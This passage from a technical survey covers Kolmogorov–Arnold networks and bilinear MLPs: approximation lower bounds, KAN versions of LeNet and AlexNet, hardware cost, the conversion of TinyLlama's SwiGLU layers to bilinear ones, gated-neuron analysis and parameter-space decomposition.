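Liu and colleagues' claim about high-dimensional problems was that KANs avoid exponential growth when the function has a suitable structure. They acknowledged that no such escape exists for smooth functions in general. Ni and colleagues have now proved how bad the worst case is for spline KANs. Take all functions of d inputs whose values and derivatives up to order n are at most 1 in size. To approximate every one of them to within ε, a KAN needs at least

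P ≥ C(ε₀/ε)^(d/4n)

parameters, where C and the threshold ε₀ don't depend on the number of inputs. If n is 1 and ε is a sixteenth of ε₀, the bound is C × 2ᵈ, so every additional input doubles it.

The proof is a counting argument. Dividing the range of each of the d inputs into N intervals gives Nᵈ cells, each of which may or may not contain a small bump. A network that can approximate all these functions must be able to produce every pattern of bumps. A network with W weights, built from powers of ReLU, can produce every pattern for at most about W² cells. Ni and colleagues show that a KAN with P parameters can be rewritten as such a network with at most about P² weights, so P⁴ must be at least about Nᵈ.

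The theorem covers KANs made only of splines, without the swish term that Liu and colleagues add to each curve and without multiplication nodes. The same argument gives exponential growth for MLPs built from powers of ReLU, so the theorem doesn't show that KANs are worse than MLPs. Years before KANs appeared, researchers had shown that suitably connected MLPs also avoid the exponential growth when the function is made of simple steps.

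Liu and colleagues reported that KANs fitted several test functions much better than MLPs did. In another experiment, Ni and colleagues built accurate KANs for four of these functions directly from the known formulas, then converted them into MLPs that use the cube of ReLU. The converted MLPs were equally accurate, although they had more parameters. MLPs can therefore represent these functions, and the KANs' advantage was that ordinary training found a good solution. That is still an advantage for someone who doesn't know the formula.

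### Large images and slow curves

Dahal and colleagues tested KANs on larger images by rebuilding two well-known image classifiers, LeNet and AlexNet, with a learnable curve in place of each weight in the image filters. They trained LeNet, a small network, on MNIST. AlexNet is a much larger network for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

| | LeNet | LeNet with KAN filters | AlexNet | AlexNet with KAN filters |
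|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 98.8% | 56.6% | 42.8% |
| Parameters | 61,750 | 82,128 | 61.1 million | 39.8 million |
| Operations per image | 0.43 million | 3.3 million | 0.71 billion | 1.61 billion |
| Time per image | 0.7 ms | 3.0 ms | 1.8 ms | 7.4 ms |

On the digits, the KAN version is almost as accurate but about four times slower. On ImageNet it is nearly 14 points behind, but the comparison is uneven. The KAN version has about a third fewer parameters, and Dahal and colleagues compared it with a ready-made AlexNet instead of training both networks the same way. The KAN version took 48 days to train on four old GPUs, compared with three days for AlexNet. The AlexNet figure is an estimate from the original report, so the sixteenfold difference is only a rough guide.

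They also varied the grid size in the smaller network. Going from four to eight raised accuracy by 0.19 percentage points and the amount of arithmetic by 77%. A grid size of 16 made the network slower still and slightly less accurate. In Alves and Vicente's small language model, finer grids also made the curves harder to name without noticeably improving predictions. On tasks like these, a network with a coarse grid needs less computation, is easier to read, and is nearly as accurate.

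Hou and colleagues report in their critical review that KANs run between 1.36 and 100 times slower than MLPs. The range is wide partly because speed depends on the hardware and the program. In *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Khalid, Freire and colleagues (2026) explain one reason KANs are slower. GPUs are fastest when they do the same operation on large blocks of numbers, so programs usually compute every bump of every spline. By the standard formula, a cubic spline on 50 intervals takes 1,563 operations, while one connection in an MLP takes two, a multiplication and an addition.

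But only four of the bumps are nonzero at any one point. A purpose-built chip could look up those four and ignore the rest, however fine the grid. Khalid and colleagues calculate that a spline KAN would then need about six times as many multiplications as an MLP of the same shape. If both networks have two hidden layers, a KAN with 25 to 29 nodes per layer would need about as much arithmetic as an MLP with 64 per layer.

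These are calculations. Nobody in the study built a chip or checked whether the narrower KAN would be as accurate. The calculations also leave out the time needed to fetch numbers from memory. A KAN has to store the heights of all its bumps even though it uses only four at a time, so it would fill a chip's fast memory sooner than an MLP would.

### Are large models using either design?

In 2024, Pearce and colleagues listed the gates in several large language models. Llama, Mistral, Mixtral and PaLM used swish, and Gemma used GELU. There seems to be no public example of a large deployed language model with bilinear MLPs or KAN layers, although companies keep many model designs secret.

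For bilinear MLPs, performance alone is a weak explanation for this, since the measured penalty in language models is only a few per cent. More likely, developers would get little in return. Even Riggs can't yet interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, so a company that accepted the penalty today would have a model that is easier to analyse in principle but that nobody can explain. KANs also have a much larger slowdown.

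### Turning a SwiGLU model into a bilinear one

Researchers may not have to train large bilinear models from scratch. As the section on bilinear layers explained, the swish function z × sigmoid(βz) becomes z/2 when β is 0, which makes a SwiGLU layer bilinear. Most models that use swish set β to 1. The table shows what happens to two values of z as β falls:

| β | Output for z = 2 | Output for z = −2 |
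|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | −0.54 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | −0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |

Both outputs fall by 0.76, but the gate that receives −2 goes from nearly closed to letting through a signal as strong as the one for 2, with the opposite sign. A neuron that was almost inactive on some text is now active there, so the model's weights have to adapt.

Pearce and colleagues tried this on TinyLlama-1.1B, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, already trained on 3 trillion tokens. In the workshop experiments, they trained it on about 105 million more tokens, either lowering β gradually or setting it to 0 immediately. Both versions ended with the same loss, so lowering β gradually may not matter much.

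The later experiment used 400 million tokens. β fell steadily to 0 over the first 120 million, and training continued on the remaining 280 million. For comparison, another copy of TinyLlama was trained on the same amount of text with β unchanged, because the new text came from a different source than the model's original training data and adapting to it would change the loss in any case. The bilinear version finished with a loss about 0.05 higher than the comparison copy, so it typically gave the correct token a probability about 5% lower.

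The conversion took only a single GPU and about 0.013% as much text as the original training. The gap was still shrinking at the end, and Pearce and colleagues expect that longer training and a better schedule would reduce it further, but they tried only one schedule in the later experiment. No one has shown that the gap would close completely, or that conversion works equally well for much larger models.

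A more basic problem is that the eigenvectors exactly describe the converted model's bilinear layers, not the layers of the original TinyLlama. Training could preserve most of the original's features and circuits while it adapts the weights, or it could replace some of them. Pearce and colleagues report only the loss, and two models with similar losses can work differently. To explain the original using the converted model, someone would first have to find the same features in both and check that changing them has the same effects.

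This hardly matters to someone who plans to use the converted model itself. A company could convert a model, test it and deploy the bilinear version, and any reading of the weights would apply to the model in use. The attention layers would still contain a softmax, though, so only the MLPs would be exactly readable.

By contrast, the eigenvectors of Belrose and Rigg's quadratic approximation (see the section on image classifiers) describe the original network, but only approximately.

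### Reading gated neurons as they are

It is also possible to learn something from the weights of a SwiGLU layer without converting it. Each neuron has three lists of weights: w, which reads a signal from the input, v, which controls the gate, and p, which determines what the neuron writes. The neuron adds

(w · x) × swish(v · x) × p

to the model's activations. Comparing the directions of w and p shows whether the neuron strengthens or weakens the signal it reads.

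Suppose w = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and p = (0.5, 0). At the input (3, 2), the dot product with w is 3 and the gate is swish(2) ≈ 1.76. The neuron therefore adds about 2.64 to the first entry, raising it from 3 to 5.64. If p were (−0.5, 0), the entry would fall to 0.36. If p were (0, 0.5), the neuron would add 2.64 to the second entry instead of the first.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, applied this idea to 12 language models. They measured the cosine similarity between each neuron's input and output weights. They called neurons that strengthen what they read "enrichment" neurons and those that weaken it "depletion" neurons. Enrichment neurons dominated the early and middle layers, while later layers tended more towards depletion. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early neurons add to the model's representation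 of a concept, as a first step in recalling facts about it.

In one respect, this kind of reading works better for SwiGLU than for a bilinear layer. The swish function never falls below about −0.28, so a neuron that strengthens a signal on some inputs will almost never weaken it much on others. In a bilinear layer, the gate can take any value. With v · x = −2, the enrichment neuron in the example would contribute 3 × (−2) × 0.5 = −3 and cancel the signal. The label "enrichment" would be wrong for the negative half of the gate's possible values.

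The comparison describes how one neuron's weights relate to one another, but not how thousands of neurons jointly produce an output. It has no equivalent of the interaction matrix, which adds up the contributions of all the neurons exactly. The cosine also doesn't show what the signal means. A neuron may strengthen a direction that mixes several concepts, and a researcher would still have to look at text, or at features from a sparse autoencoder, to find out which ones.

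### Splitting the weights of an ordinary network

Sharkey later worked on another way of working with weights, one that doesn't require a special architecture. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which he wrote with Braun, Bushnaq and others, proposes splitting all of a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. A training procedure looks for simple components, only a few of which the network needs for any given input. If it succeeds, each component might correspond to one mechanism, even when that mechanism is spread over many neurons or several layers. The first demonstrations used toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. Unlike an eigendecomposition, the method needs data and a second round of training, and the result depends on how strongly that training favours simple components. The network also remains as nonlinear as before,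 so its output is not the sum of what the components would produce separately, whereas the terms of a bilinear layer's interaction matrix always add up to the layer's output.
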